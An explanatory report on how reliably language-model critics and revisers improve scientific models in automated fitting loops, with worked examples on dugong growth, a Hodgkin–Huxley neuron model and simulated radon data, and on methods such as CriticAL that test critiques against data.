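# Reliability of critiques and code revisions by language models in iterative scientific model fitting

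## How a language model criticises and rewrites a scientific model

A scientific model is a set of equations, or a simulator, that describes how a system produces data. Epidemiologists write such models for the spread of an infection, pharmacologists for the passage of a drug through the body, and neuroscientists for the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. Researchers build a model slowly, by writing down equations, fitting them to measurements, looking at where the result goes wrong and changing the equations.

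Since about 2024, researchers have handed much of this work to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The language model writes a scientific model as a short program, and ordinary statistical software fits that program to data. Another call to a language model, the critic, then produces a written critique of what is wrong with the fitted model, often with a cause and a proposed fix. A further call, the reviser, rewrites the code, usually with the critique in its prompt, and the cycle repeats. A wrong critique can lead the reviser to add a mechanism that the real system does not have, and the rewritten model may still fit the data better than the old one.

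### A growth curve for 27 dugongs

A very small data set is enough to show all the parts. MultiBUGS's *Dugongs*, a worked example for a statistics package, lists the ages and lengths of 27 dugongs, or sea cows. The youngest is one year old and 1.80 m long, the oldest 31.5 years old and 2.57 m long. Young dugongs grow fast and older ones hardly at all, so the example uses a curve that flattens out:

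length = α − β × γ^age + noise

Here α is the length the curve approaches in old age, β is how far below α a newborn starts, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that remains after each further year.

The form of this equation is the model's structure. The model's parameters are the numbers that the form leaves open (α, β, γ and the typical size of the noise), and fitting means finding values for them that suit the data. With α = 2.65, β = 0.97 and γ = 0.86, the curve predicts 1.82 m at one year, 2.44 m at ten years and 2.64 m at 31.5 years. The animals of those ages measured 1.80, 2.50 and 2.57 m. The residuals are the differences between the observed and predicted values.

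A straight line fits the data less well than the curve. The best-fitting line is length = 2.02 + 0.029 × age, and its typical error is about 15 cm, against 9 cm for the curve. All five of the youngest animals are shorter than the line predicts, and so are the two oldest, while 15 of the 20 in between are longer. Changing the slope or intercept can't remove this pattern, because no straight line levels off as the lengths do. Fitting software can only adjust the parameters of the equation it is given, so the critic's job is to notice the bend and propose a different equation.

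Most systems in this field fit models using Bayesian methods. The likelihood is the probability that the model, with given parameter values, assigns to the observed data. The prior describes how plausible the analyst considers each parameter value before seeing the data. For example, MultiBUGS lets α lie anywhere between 0 and 100 m, which assumes very little about its value. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each parameter value is given the data. A fitted model is therefore a range of curves, some more plausible than others. Drawing curves from that range according to their plausibility and adding noise produces simulated dugong lengths, whose distribution is called the posterior predictive distribution. A posterior predictive check compares these simulated data with the real data.

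A model can match the animals used to fit it and still predict new ones badly, so a fair score has to use data that were not used in the fit. The common score here is the expected log predictive density (ELPD). In its leave-one-out form, the software fits the model to 26 of the 27 dugongs and takes the logarithm of the probability density that the fitted model gives to the remaining animal's length. It does this for every animal (in practice with a shortcut that avoids 27 refits) and adds up the results. A higher ELPD means better predictions. Densities, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1, which is why the ELPDs for the dugongs are positive.

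Strictly held-out data are used neither to fit a model nor to give feedback on it. Leave-one-out scoring excludes each data point from the fit used to predict it, but the data are not strictly held out if the score affects which model is kept or what the critic writes.

### Box's cycle

From the 1960s, the statistician George Box worked on the idea of alternating between fitting a model and criticising it. In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, Box (1982) argued that science needs two kinds of inference, but that statisticians kept looking for only one. Estimation takes a model as given and combines it with the data. Criticism compares the model with the data and studies the difference, which Box wrote as model minus data.

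He insisted that estimation cannot replace criticism, because the posterior "can supply no information about the adequacy of the model". For example, a straight line fitted to the dugong data has a posterior for its slope, just as the curve has one for γ, but the range of plausible slopes does not show that the data bend. To find the bend, one has to check whether the model would often produce data like these.

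People are very good at finding patterns in residuals, and science depends on this skill, but Box also warned that "some pattern or other can be seen in almost any set of data". He wanted formal tests to keep the skill in check. When a language model looks at a plot and writes a paragraph about it, there is no such check unless the system's designers add one.

In *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat*, Blei (2014) named the cycle Box's loop: build a model, compute its posterior, criticise the fit, revise, and stop when the model is good enough for its purpose. Box treated a fault in the model as a reason to plan the next experiment, and he complained that students who only re-examined fixed data sets got a false picture of science. Blei, however, extended the loop to data that did not come from designed experiments. The first language-model versions also worked with fixed data, so data on the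 same 27 animals are used both to critique the model and to evaluate the revision.

### BoxLM, step by step

In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) turned Box's loop into a program called BoxLM, the early form of the method. It used GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that reads images as well as text. For the dugongs, it ran three rounds with eight candidate programs in each.

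1. **Proposal.** The prompt contains the data as a table or a plot, with a short description of the data set and of each column. From the second round on, it also contains the three best programs of the previous round and the latest critique. The instructions tell the language model to describe the data, sketch an approach and state its hypotheses before it writes any code.
2. **Fitting.** Each candidate is a probabilistic program: code that lists the unknown quantities, their priors and the way they generate data. General-purpose software, here the Python library PyMC, can fit any such program by drawing thousands of samples from its posterior, so nobody has to work out a special method for each new equation. Some programs fail at this stage. Across the four data sets in this part of the study, PyMC could fit and score 78% of the programs when GPT-4V received the data as text, and 70% when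 it received only plots.
3. **Score.** Each program that survives gets a leave-one-out ELPD.
4. **Summary of predictions.** The software simulates data from the fitted program and records the mean and the variance of the predictions at every data point. For the dugongs, that is an expected length and a spread at each age.
5. **Critique.** A separate call receives up to twelve of the best programs so far, with their scores, these means and variances, and the data. It returns a text that sums up what the programs have tried and suggests what to try next.
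6. **Next prompt.** That text and the best programs go into the proposal prompt, and the loop returns to the first step.

The proposal call ran with some randomness, so that the eight candidates would differ, and the critic with as little as possible.

Given the real column names, BoxLM settled on the von Bertalanffy growth function, a standard equation in biology for how animals grow:

length = L∞ × (1 − e^(−k × (age − t₀))) + noise

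L∞ is the final length, k the speed of growth and t₀ the age at which the curve would reach zero length. Li and colleagues report an ELPD of 23.40 for BoxLM's program, slightly better than the 22.52 for the expert's. Setting α = L∞, γ = e^(−k) and β = L∞ × e^(k × t₀) turns the von Bertalanffy function into the expert's curve, so the two programs have the same structure and their scores can differ only through their priors or through error in the computation. The gap is also tiny, equivalent to a typical density for each left-out animal of about 2.4 per metre under BoxLM's program and 2.3 under the expert's.

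BoxLM's program uses a prior that restricts L∞ to between 0 and 3 m, and a comment in the code explains the limit as "bounded by observed data". The longest animal in the data measures 2.72 m. A prior should express what was known before the measurements, but this one was based on them, including those that the leave-one-out score later treats as unseen. This leak probably has little effect with 27 sea cows and a smooth curve, but the score cannot reveal it.

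The critique is the least developed part of BoxLM. Li and colleagues give the example "von Bertalanffy growth function with informative priors", which names a model to try but no failure that could be compared with the data.

By 2026, researchers were running the same loop with much stronger language models on harder problems. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) applies its system, ModelSMC, to epidemics, to the hormonal control of potassium in the kidney and to nerve cells. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) covers enzyme reactions, blood glucose and nerve cells. In cognitive science, the loop again includes new experiments, as Box's did. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) and *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories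 with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describe systems that recruit people online, collect new data and use them to revise theories of human judgement.

ModelSMC and the Model Discovery Agent rank their candidates by marginal likelihood instead of ELPD. Marginal likelihood is the probability a model assigns to the data, averaged over its parameter values and weighted by the prior. A model flexible enough to produce almost any data scores lower because its probability is spread over many possible datasets, though the score depends heavily on the priors.

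### What the critic receives

A critic can use only the information in its prompt and what it learned about the subject in training. The straight-line model of the dugongs shows how much this limit matters.

| In the prompt | What a critic can work out | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | The equation lets dugongs grow for ever, which is biologically absurd | Whether the 27 animals show any levelling off |
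| Code and a score | Another program predicts better | Where the line goes wrong, and why |
| Residuals | The line overshoots at both ends of the age range | Whether chance alone would often produce such a pattern |
| Plots of data and predictions | The same bend, at a glance | The exact size of small errors |
| The data themselves | Any of the above, given the means to calculate | How anyone measured the ages |

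If a language model is given only the scientific model's code, its critique rests entirely on background knowledge and would be the same whatever the measurements were. The critique may well be right, but it is not a finding about the animals measured.

Systems differ in the feedback they give the language model. *Data-Driven Discovery of Dynamical Systems in Pharmacology using Large Language Models* (Holt, Qian and colleagues) describes an early system that computes the prediction error on a separate set of patients and has a language model reflect in words on the earlier code. In the paper's example, a lung-cancer model, the reflection is a short list of things to add, including tumour resistance and synergy between drugs. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) describes GeCCo, a program that writes cognitive models and feeds back how well each one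 predicts. ModelSMC can pass on a written assessment, numerical measures or both.

Murphy uses no written critique. A numerical check of the prediction error decides whether the current models are good enough, and if they are not, the language model receives information about the residuals and proposes new models. The critic of Prystawski and colleagues has the most freedom, because it writes its own test statistics (numbers that summarise a feature of a data set) and computes them on both the human data and data simulated from the best current model. BoxLM's critic received only means and variances, which its designers had picked in advance. Li and colleagues thought this sufficient for one-dimensional problems like the dugongs and left the choice of statistics to future work. The mean and variance at each age would not show, for example, that the errors are skewed.

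Even a capable critic cannot learn some facts about the data from the two columns of measurements alone. According to the accompanying notes, *Age and Length of Dugongs near Townsville*, the measurements are working estimates, the method for determining a dugong's age has since changed, and dugongs live for 50 to 60 years. The ages may therefore be inaccurate, although both growth equations treat them as exact, and the data stop roughly halfway through a dugong's life.

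The data contain two twelve-year-old animals, both 2.32 m long, which is about 17 cm shorter than the better model, the curve, predicts. A critic could report this correctly, explain it as a pause in growth at maturity, and propose a new term (a component added to the equation) to represent the pause. With that term the curve would pass closer to the 27 points. But the two animals may be short by chance, or somebody may have misjudged their ages. The critique would sound equally confident in every case, so a researcher, or the next call in the loop, needs other grounds for deciding when to believe it.

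## What a critique claims and how each part can be wrong

The imagined critique of the two twelve-year-old dugongs claimed that the curve is too high at that age, that the animals' growth pauses at maturity, and that a new term would correct the curve. A reviser would still have to write that term in code, which adds a fourth claim, that the code implements the term correctly. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next.

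The diagnosis is the claim that the model misfits the data in some respect. The cause is the critic's explanation of the misfit. The remedy is a change to the model that would cure it, and the implementation is the code that makes the change. For the straight-line model of the dugongs, a critique can be right up to any point and then go wrong:

| Claim | Right | Wrong, although the claims above it are right |
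|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The line is too high for the youngest and oldest animals | The line is too low for the youngest animals |
| Cause | Growth slows with age | Someone measured the youngest and oldest animals too short |
| Remedy | Use a curve that levels off | Fit a straight line to the logarithm of length |
| Implementation | α − β × γ^age | α − β × age^γ |

Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of length makes predicted length rise more steeply with age, so this remedy curves the model in the wrong direction. The faulty code swaps age and γ, and with a positive β the predicted length falls as the animal gets older.

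A critique that gets the cause wrong can still lead to a better model. For example, a critic could blame the bend on poor feeding in old age but still propose a curve that levels off. The new model would fit well, and nobody could tell from its score that the explanation was wrong. A better fit after a revision is therefore good evidence that the remedy and the code are right, but weak evidence that the critic identified the cause.

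Each claim needs its own check. A posterior predictive check tests the diagnosis, and refitting the changed model tests the remedy. A programmer can check the implementation without any data, by reading the code or running it on a few numbers. The cause is the hardest to check, because the same misfit usually has several possible causes. Telling them apart may take knowledge of the subject or a new experiment.

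### A neuron model that gets worse twice

Wahl and colleagues print one ModelSMC exchange in full, as an illustration of their prompts. It concerns the Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952, the standard description of how a nerve cell fires. The inside of a resting cell is about 70 mV more negative than the outside, and ions crossing the membrane through channels change that voltage:

C × dV/dt = I − g_Na × m³h × (V − E_Na) − g_K × n⁴ × (V − E_K) − g_leak × (V − E_leak) + noise

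V is the voltage, C the membrane's capacity to store charge and I the current the experimenter injects. Each g is a conductance, which sets how strong a current can get. Each E is a reversal potential, the voltage towards which that current pulls the cell. The gates m, h and n lie between 0 (shut) and 1 (open) and follow the voltage with a delay. During a spike, sodium channels open and pull the voltage up towards their reversal potential (+53 mV in this code), then potassium channels open and pull it back down towards theirs (−107 mV).

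The M-current is an additional potassium current, g_M × p × (V − E_K). Its gate p opens slowly when the voltage rises and stays open while the voltage is high, so the current slows firing. In the simulations in *Impact of slow K+ currents on spike generation*, a model neuron under constant input kept up its firing rate without slow potassium currents, but slowed down after the onset when it had an M-current. This slowing is called spike-frequency adaptation.

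ModelSMC's task was to find channels missing from a plain Hodgkin–Huxley model of ten recordings from mouse cortex. The software compares the model with the recordings on seven statistics: the number of spikes, the mean and standard deviation of the resting voltage, and the mean, variance, skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (weight of the extremes) of the voltage. The starting code uses six parameters and leaves four idle, which the reviser may use to add up to two channels.

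Human modellers had already tried one answer in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2020), which fitted eight parameters to recordings from the same database. Wahl and colleagues adapted their code from that paper. Six of the eight parameters match those used in the starting code. The other two are the density of a slow channel and the time constant of adaptation.

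One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, served as both critic and reviser. The score is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, averaged over the recordings, so lower is better. The printed exchange covers three models in a row:

| Model | Score | Main fault, according to the critic | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | about 26 | The idle parameters do nothing | Add an M-current |
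| M-current | 28.3 | One conductance is still idle | Add a second channel |
| Two-channel | 35.3 | The potassium reversal potential is too low | Raise it from −107 to −90 mV |

The score got worse at both steps. The plain model was also close to the best the search found. Over ten runs, the best models had a median total of 256 for the ten recordings, an average of 25.6 per recording.

Wahl and colleagues do not assess the critique of the M-current model or the revision that followed it, so the arithmetic below is this report's own check.

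### An idle parameter is not a misfit

The critic rated the idle conductance "critical", the highest of four severity levels, and asked for a second channel to use it. The parameter is indeed idle, but that is a fact about the code and would be just as true if the recordings came from a different cell or the model matched them perfectly.

An idle parameter can't even hurt the score. Call the working parameters θ and the idle one u. The marginal likelihood averages over both:

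p(data) = ∫∫ p(data | θ, u) p(θ) p(u) dθ du

If u has no effect, p(data | θ, u) equals p(data | θ), the integral over u is 1, and u drops out. Only a parameter that the model uses can make the score worse.

The critic's stated reason was that the fit was very poor, particularly for the mean and spread of the resting voltage and for the skewness and kurtosis. Identifying these misfits would have required comparing the simulated and recorded values of each statistic. Wahl and colleagues gave the critic the code, a task description and a line of metrics. The metrics line they print, for the two-channel model, contains the score per recording, the total score and the number of simulations that timed out. The critique of the M-current model cites a single number, 28.3, and nothing in it indicates that the critic had the error for any individual statistic.

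A score of 28.3 does not on its own indicate a poor fit either. The score comes from a probability density, which depends on units. Expressing the mean voltage in volts instead of millivolts would lower the score by 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) without changing the model. The score is meaningful only when compared with another model's score on the same data, and the critic had none. If the critic had been given the plain model's score of about 26, the natural question would have been why adding the M-current made the score worse.

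The better diagnosis was possible. The software calculates the seven statistics for every simulation, and its likelihood estimate for given parameter values is a product of seven factors, one per statistic. Adding a table of simulated and recorded values to the prompt would have taken little extra work.

The critic's explanation was that one extra channel could not correct so many statistics at once, because the resting voltage, skewness and kurtosis are insensitive to the M-current. This contradicts the same language model's recommendation one round earlier, which favored the M-current partly because it would shift and steady the resting voltage.

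The code supports the earlier view. It sets a uniform prior, from −150 to 0 mV, on the voltage at which the M-current channel is half open. For slightly more than half of that range, the channel is more than half open at a resting voltage of −70 mV, so it must affect the resting voltage unless its conductance is tiny.

Comparing the number of channels with the number of statistics doesn't support the critique either, because the M-current model has nine working parameters for seven statistics. Having more parameters than statistics does not guarantee a fit, but Gonçalves and colleagues found that simulations from their eight-parameter model closely resembled each of the eight recordings they tried. However, Wahl and colleagues cite later work reporting systematic discrepancies between Hodgkin–Huxley models and real recordings. The M-current model may well misfit somewhere, but the critic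 had no way to know where.

The reviser had left the conductance unused on purpose. Its instructions, which were not in the critic's prompt, were to prefer fewer channels and to use both free-purpose parameters for a single channel. A comment in the code gave parsimony as the reason. The critic mentioned this comment but still treated the choice as a fault.

### The time constant that collapses

The critic's other complaint concerned how quickly the M-current's gate moves. A gate's time constant is roughly the time it needs to cover two thirds of the distance to its target. The code calculates it as

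τ = τ_max / (3.3 × (e^d + e^−d)), with d = (V − V_half) / 20

where V_half is the half-open voltage and τ_max is a parameter. According to the critic, τ becomes so short during a spike that the gate follows each spike instead of responding slowly, which destroys the adaptation. This formula was the critic's own proposal from the round before.

For its example, the critic set V_half to −35 mV and the peak of the spike to +40 mV, which gives d = 3.75. It put e^d + e^−d, which is the same as 2cosh(3.75), at about 84, and concluded that τ falls to τ_max/277. The correct value is 42.5, so the divisor is 140. With τ_max at 1,000 ms, the formula gives:

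| Voltage | e^d + e^−d | Divisor | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60 mV (between spikes) | 3.8 | 12.5 | 80 ms |
| −35 mV (half open) | 2.0 | 6.6 | 152 ms |
| +40 mV (peak of a spike) | 42.5 | 140 | 7 ms |
| +40 mV, critic's figure | 84 | 277 | 3.6 ms |

The critic's estimate was off by a factor of two, but the critic was right that the time constant falls sharply during a spike. It drops to about a twentieth of its value at half-opening.

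The claim that the collapse destroys adaptation is separate, and a rough calculation suggests it is wrong. Suppose each spike holds the voltage at +40 mV for 1 ms and the cell then spends 50 ms at −60 mV, where the gate would settle at 8% open. With the time constants in the table, each spike moves the gate 13% of the way towards fully open, and the gate closes much more slowly afterwards. After several spikes, it is about 20% open just before each new one, so the brake builds up. With the critic's divisor of 277, the gate would be 28% open at that point. If the time constant were 152 ms at every voltage, the gate would hardly move during a spike and would settle at 9% open.

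Real spikes have a more complicated shape, and a larger conductance can make up for a gate that barely opens, so only a simulation of the whole model could settle the question, and the critic didn't have one either. It also reported that the fitted τ_max was compensating "in pathological ways", although its metrics included no fitted parameter values. The recordings may not help much with this question anyway. Gonçalves and colleagues found that their recordings constrained the adaptation time constant and the density of slow channels only weakly compared with, for example, the density of sodium channels.

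### A fix that does nothing

The critic proposed two ways to keep the time constant from collapsing. The first was a line of code that replaces the denominator with 1 whenever it falls below 1:

τ = τ_max / max(1, 3.3 × (e^d + e^−d))

This line can never have any effect. The sum e^d + e^−d is smallest at d = 0, where it equals 2, so the denominator never falls below 6.6. The revised program would produce exactly the same voltages as the old one.

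The line would also be wrong if the limit took effect. It was meant to set a minimum for τ, but τ gets smaller as the denominator grows, so a minimum for the denominator sets a maximum for τ. The critic should have capped the denominator instead. A cap of 20, for instance, would keep τ at or above 50 ms when τ_max is 1,000 ms.

Here the diagnosis (the time constant collapses) is right, and the remedy (give it a minimum) would at least prevent the collapse, but the implementation fails. If the reviser had used this line, the score would have changed only by random error in the estimate. Anyone reading the log would have concluded that a minimum time constant doesn't help, even though none had actually been applied.

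A reviser can also repair a faulty implementation. When the critic first proposed the M-current, one line of its code divided by C where the program already does. The reviser left out the extra division. The error would have had no effect here because C is 1, but it would matter in a model with a different capacitance.

### What the reviser did

The reviser ignored the useless line and used the critic's alternative, a time constant that is the same at every voltage. It also added the second channel, the h-current, which opens when the voltage is unusually low and raises it, here towards −30 mV.

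Making the time constant the same at every voltage has a side effect that neither the critic nor the reviser mentioned. Wahl and colleagues fix each parameter's prior in advance, and the prior for this one is uniform up to 3,000 ms. The time constant at half-opening used to be the parameter divided by 6.6, and is now the parameter itself. The code comments give 50 to 500 ms as typical for an M-current. Before the revision, about 89% of the prior range put the time constant at half-opening in that interval, and now only 15% does. As a result, the M-current is too slow in most of the models that the marginal likelihood averages over.

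The h-current adds another wide prior, which allows conductances up to 120 mS/cm². In its next message, the critic gave the physiological range as 0.05 to 5 mS/cm².

With both the new time constant and the h-current in the model, the score rose from 28.3 to 35.3. The score is logarithmic, so a rise of 7 means that a typical recording is about 1,100 times less probable under the new model. The h-current may be the wrong mechanism, it may be the right one with a bad prior, or the new time constant may have done the damage. Because the reviser made both changes at once, the score alone does not show which explanation is right. Fitting one model with only the new time constant and another with only the h-current would have shown this.

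The critic's guess appears as fact in the comments of the revised code. According to the comments, the h-current "corrects" the mean and spread of the resting voltage, but nobody had measured an error in either statistic. The next critic's prompt included these comments along with the code.

The next critique blamed the potassium reversal potential of −107 mV, which it called far too low for a cortical cell. That value may be too low, but all three models use it, so it can't explain why the last model scores so much worse than the first. The line that sets it is also outside the parts of the starting code that Wahl and colleagues allowed the reviser to edit.

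The critic then objected to the h-current settings it had proposed. It correctly calculated that 19% of the channels would be open at −70 mV, and it suggested reducing that share with a gentler slope of 10 to 12 mV instead of 7. The open share is 1/(1 + e^((V + 80)/k)), where k is the slope, so the change would instead increase the share at −70 mV to 27% for k = 10 and 30% for k = 12.

A second channel may still have been a good idea. Wahl and colleagues report high weights for some models with a persistent sodium or A-type potassium current, which in their classification occur only alongside an M-current. But the M-current on its own ranked first in nine of ten runs. A suggestion can be right for reasons the critic never gave, so rejecting every badly argued proposal would throw out some good ones. Fitting the proposed models is the way to tell which proposals are good.

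### False alarms, missed faults and harmful revisions

A false alarm is a reported fault that the model does not have. The idle conductance is a clear example. A report also counts as a false alarm if chance would often produce a pattern as large as the one it describes, so the complaint about the two short dugongs may be one.

A missed fault is a real fault that the critique leaves out. The M-current model's priors are a likely example. They allow a half-open voltage as low as −150 mV and a conductance as high as 10 mS/cm², a hundred times the value in *Impact of slow K+ currents on spike generation*. The code's comments list both ranges, but the critic never questioned them, even after objecting to the h-current's range.

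A harmful revision makes the model worse, either because it predicts new data less well or because it contradicts established facts about the system. Adding the h-current and fixing the time constant was harmful by ModelSMC's score. This judgment is provisional because the revision was not tested on new data. The prompt describes the recordings as held out, but the same ten recordings are used to compute the score that guides the search.

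These errors can occur independently. A false alarm does no harm if the reviser ignores it, and a reviser can make a harmful change even when the diagnosis is correct, for example by modelling the logarithm of length in response to the bend in the dugong data.

The critic's required output format can produce false alarms. In ModelSMC, the critic may leave the list of detailed issues empty, but it must always name a main issue and its location in the code, and the format has no field for reporting that the model is good enough. The reviser is instructed to stop adding channels once the model describes the data adequately, but it always has to judge this with a new criticism in its prompt.

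A false-alarm rate can mean either the share of sound models that the critic complains about or the share of its complaints that are false. Suppose a critic reviews 100 models, of which 20 have a fault and 80 are sound. It finds all 20 faults but also complains about 40 of the sound models. The first rate is then one-half, and the second is two-thirds, because 40 of the 60 complaints are false. The second rate rises as the models improve, because fewer real faults remain to be found, so the same critic's complaints become less trustworthy late in a search. Measuring any of these rates requires models whose faults the experimenter already knows, for example because the experimenter put them there.

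## Unjustified new terms and how to test a critique against data

A new term is unjustified if it was added without evidence that the model needed it. That evidence can be a misfit in the data that the term would remove, or outside knowledge, such as recordings showing that the type of cell being modeled has a certain ion channel. For example, the only evidence for adding a growth pause at age twelve to a model of dugong growth would be two short animals. An unjustified term may still turn out to be right, but until somebody tests it, there is no reason to believe in the mechanism it represents.

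Refitting the model to the same data is a poor test of whether a new term is justified. Suppose a reviser adds the term c × x to a regression, where x is a useless column. The software can always set c to 0 and recover the old model, so the fit can't get worse. It nearly always gets slightly better, because x matches some of the noise by chance. Held-out scores and penalties for extra parameters help remove some useless terms, but a small one may worsen the score so little that it stays in the model.

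### Why critics propose so many

A critic is prompted to find faults, and the output format often gives it no way to report that it found none, as in ModelSMC. Language models are also trained on many papers in which scientists extended models like the one in the prompt, so they can suggest a plausible new term from the column names alone.

Prompting a model for more criticism can make it reject more correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged whether short programs met a written requirement. On one benchmark, it rejected 184 correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 451 when a richer prompt also asked for an explanation.

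Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and found a much smaller effect. On carefully checked labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when it also asked for an explanation and a fix. Some apparent false alarms were correct, since Farrag found real defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit of the benchmarks' labels.

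Critiquing a scientific model is harder than reviewing code, though. A code reviewer can compare the program with its requirement and find nothing wrong, but every scientific model leaves something out, so a critic can always name something real that the equations omit.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested a harder case with GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest language models of 2026. They trained eight statistical models to predict how stroke patients fare, made 24 copies of them, and planted one flaw in each copy. Astra could query a model but not see its code. They asked Astra to list the model's problems, without mentioning planted flaws.

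Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, but it also reported many other supposed flaws. A program could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60% of those failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. They had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities that were too small to count, typically enough to move a 50% risk to 54%. However, 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

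Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships it had found in the clean models. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of variables. Liu and Yang then kept only the relationships that passed a plain regression test on the original data, and 33% of those held. Candidates from an automatic regression scan, with no language model involved, held about as often after passing the same test (30%). Most of the improvement therefore came from testing against data, and a critic for scientific models can use the same kind of filter.

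### Twenty critiques of a radon model

Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, built such a filter into a critic. They are the BoxLM team with one new member, and CriticAL is the name of their program. To see whether it prevents unjustified terms, they simulated a dataset in which they knew the right answer. It concerns radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses:

radon = a + b × uranium + c × floor + noise

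The variable "floor" records whether the measurement came from the basement or the first floor. The dataset also has two decoy columns, county and soil, which have plausible names but do not appear in the equation. The starting model uses only uranium, so floor is the one missing term.

For comparison, an unaided critic received the model's code, the full data, and the mean and variance of the model's predictions, much as BoxLM's critic does. Each method produced twenty critiques, and BoxLM's reviser then rewrote the model.

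| | Unaided critic | CriticAL |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques that reached the reviser | 20 | 5 |
| Content | Generic suggestions for extending the model | Four name floor; one says the range of radon values is wrong |
| Terms the reviser added | Often every available column, decoys included | Mostly floor |

The language model inside CriticAL had less information than the unaided critic, because it was given neither the data nor the predictions. But unlike the unaided critic, whose suggestions were never tested, it had to express each proposed criticism as a calculation, and 15 of its 20 criticisms failed when the software ran the calculations.

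The fifth critique that passed was right that the model got the range of radon values wrong, but it didn't indicate why, and the reviser responded by adding columns greedily. A correct critique can therefore also lead to unjustified terms if it doesn't identify a cause.

County was a reasonable suggestion, since one of the published radon models that Li and colleagues use later in the same paper gives each county its own intercept. It was wrong only for these data, and no one could have learned that from the code or the column names. This example uses one simulated dataset with one missing term, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

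### Turning a suspicion into a test

CriticAL works in five steps.

1. **Proposal.** A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, reads a description of the dataset, the column names and the scientific model's code. It writes a test statistic as a short Python function that takes a dataset and returns one number.
2. **Simulation.** The software computes that number on the real data and on m datasets simulated from the fitted model.
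3. **Comparison.** It counts how often the simulated number is at least as large as the real one.
4. **Correction.** It adjusts the result for the number of statistics it has tried.
5. **Critique.** A second call to the language model describes each discrepancy in words. The reviser receives this text, the code of the statistic and the code of the scientific model.

The count in the third step gives the posterior predictive p-value:

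p = (number of simulated datasets with T(simulated) ≥ T(real)) / m

where T is the test statistic. A small p means that the fitted model rarely produces a value as large as the real one.

Made-up numbers for the radon example show why the choice of statistic matters. Suppose there are 900 houses, 180 of them measured on the first floor, where radon is 0.6 units lower. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 and that uranium is the same on both floors. The uranium-only model has nowhere to put the floor difference except in its noise, so the fitted noise variance comes out at

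0.7² + 0.6² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.55

which is a standard deviation of 0.74. Data simulated from this model have the same overall spread as the real data, and a test of total variance finds nothing wrong.

Now let T be the basement mean minus the first-floor mean. In the simulated datasets, T varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.74 × √(1/180 + 1/720), or about 0.06. The real value is about 0.6, almost ten standard deviations away, so p is 0. If T instead compares two soil types, the real value will usually fall within the range of the simulated values, and the suspicion about soil is dropped.

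Li and colleagues call a statistic like this one "sliced" because it compares parts of the data. GPT-4 Turbo often proposed sliced statistics without special prompting about radon or floors. On real datasets, these revealed misfits that the same statistics computed on the whole dataset did not.

### Twenty-four tests at once

In its main experiments CriticAL writes 24 statistics for each model. If the model is perfect, each test has a 5% chance of giving p ≤ 0.05 anyway. For 24 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

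1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71

If 24 test statistics were independent, a critic that reported every p-value below 0.05 would flag 71% of perfect models. The real figure would be lower because the statistics are correlated (24 copies of one statistic carry only a 5% risk), but nobody knows how strongly in advance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/24 = 0.0021. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of at least one false positive stays at or below 24 × 0.0021 = 0.05, however much the tests overlap. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. For a normally distributed statistic, the real value must lie about 2.9 standard deviations above the simulated mean to count as significant, instead of 1.6.

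The lower threshold also needs more simulation. With m simulated datasets, the smallest p-value above zero is 1/m, so m must be at least 480 to resolve a threshold of 0.0021. With 100 datasets, a statistic passes only if none of them reaches the real value. This happens by chance with a probability of about 1/101, which is nearly five times the corrected threshold. Over 24 independent tests, the risk of a false alarm is then 21%, although the critic would report it as 5%. Some of CriticAL's published critiques quote a p-value of 0.0, which means that no simulated dataset reached the real value.

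The correction covers one round of criticism. If a loop repeats the procedure five times on an adequate model, with new statistics each time, the risk can rise again to about 23%.

### False alarms on simulated data

Li and colleagues measured CriticAL's false-alarm rate on data simulated from three known models: a Student's t distribution, which produces occasional extreme values; a model of counts that vary more than a Poisson model allows; and a generalised linear model. They paired each dataset with either the model that generated it or one that lacked an important feature. They ran CriticAL on twenty fresh datasets for each pairing, which gave 60 sound cases and 60 faulty ones.

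The baseline was a simpler critic that always tests the mean and the variance. It cannot detect when extreme values are too frequent for a fitted normal distribution, because fitting matches the distribution's mean and variance to the data. CriticAL proposed the kurtosis for this case and the ratio of variance to mean for the counts.

CriticAL found more of the real faults than the baseline at every false-alarm rate, and its false-alarm rate closely followed the chosen threshold. The second result is approximate, because a 5% rate in 60 sound cases is only three false alarms.

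### Thirty-six published models

The next experiment used 36 pairs from a public collection called PosteriorDB, including the dugong data. Each pair consists of a real dataset and a model that experts had written for it. The pairs cover far fewer than 36 subjects, since 27 of them concern radon, children's test scores, earnings or mesquite bushes.

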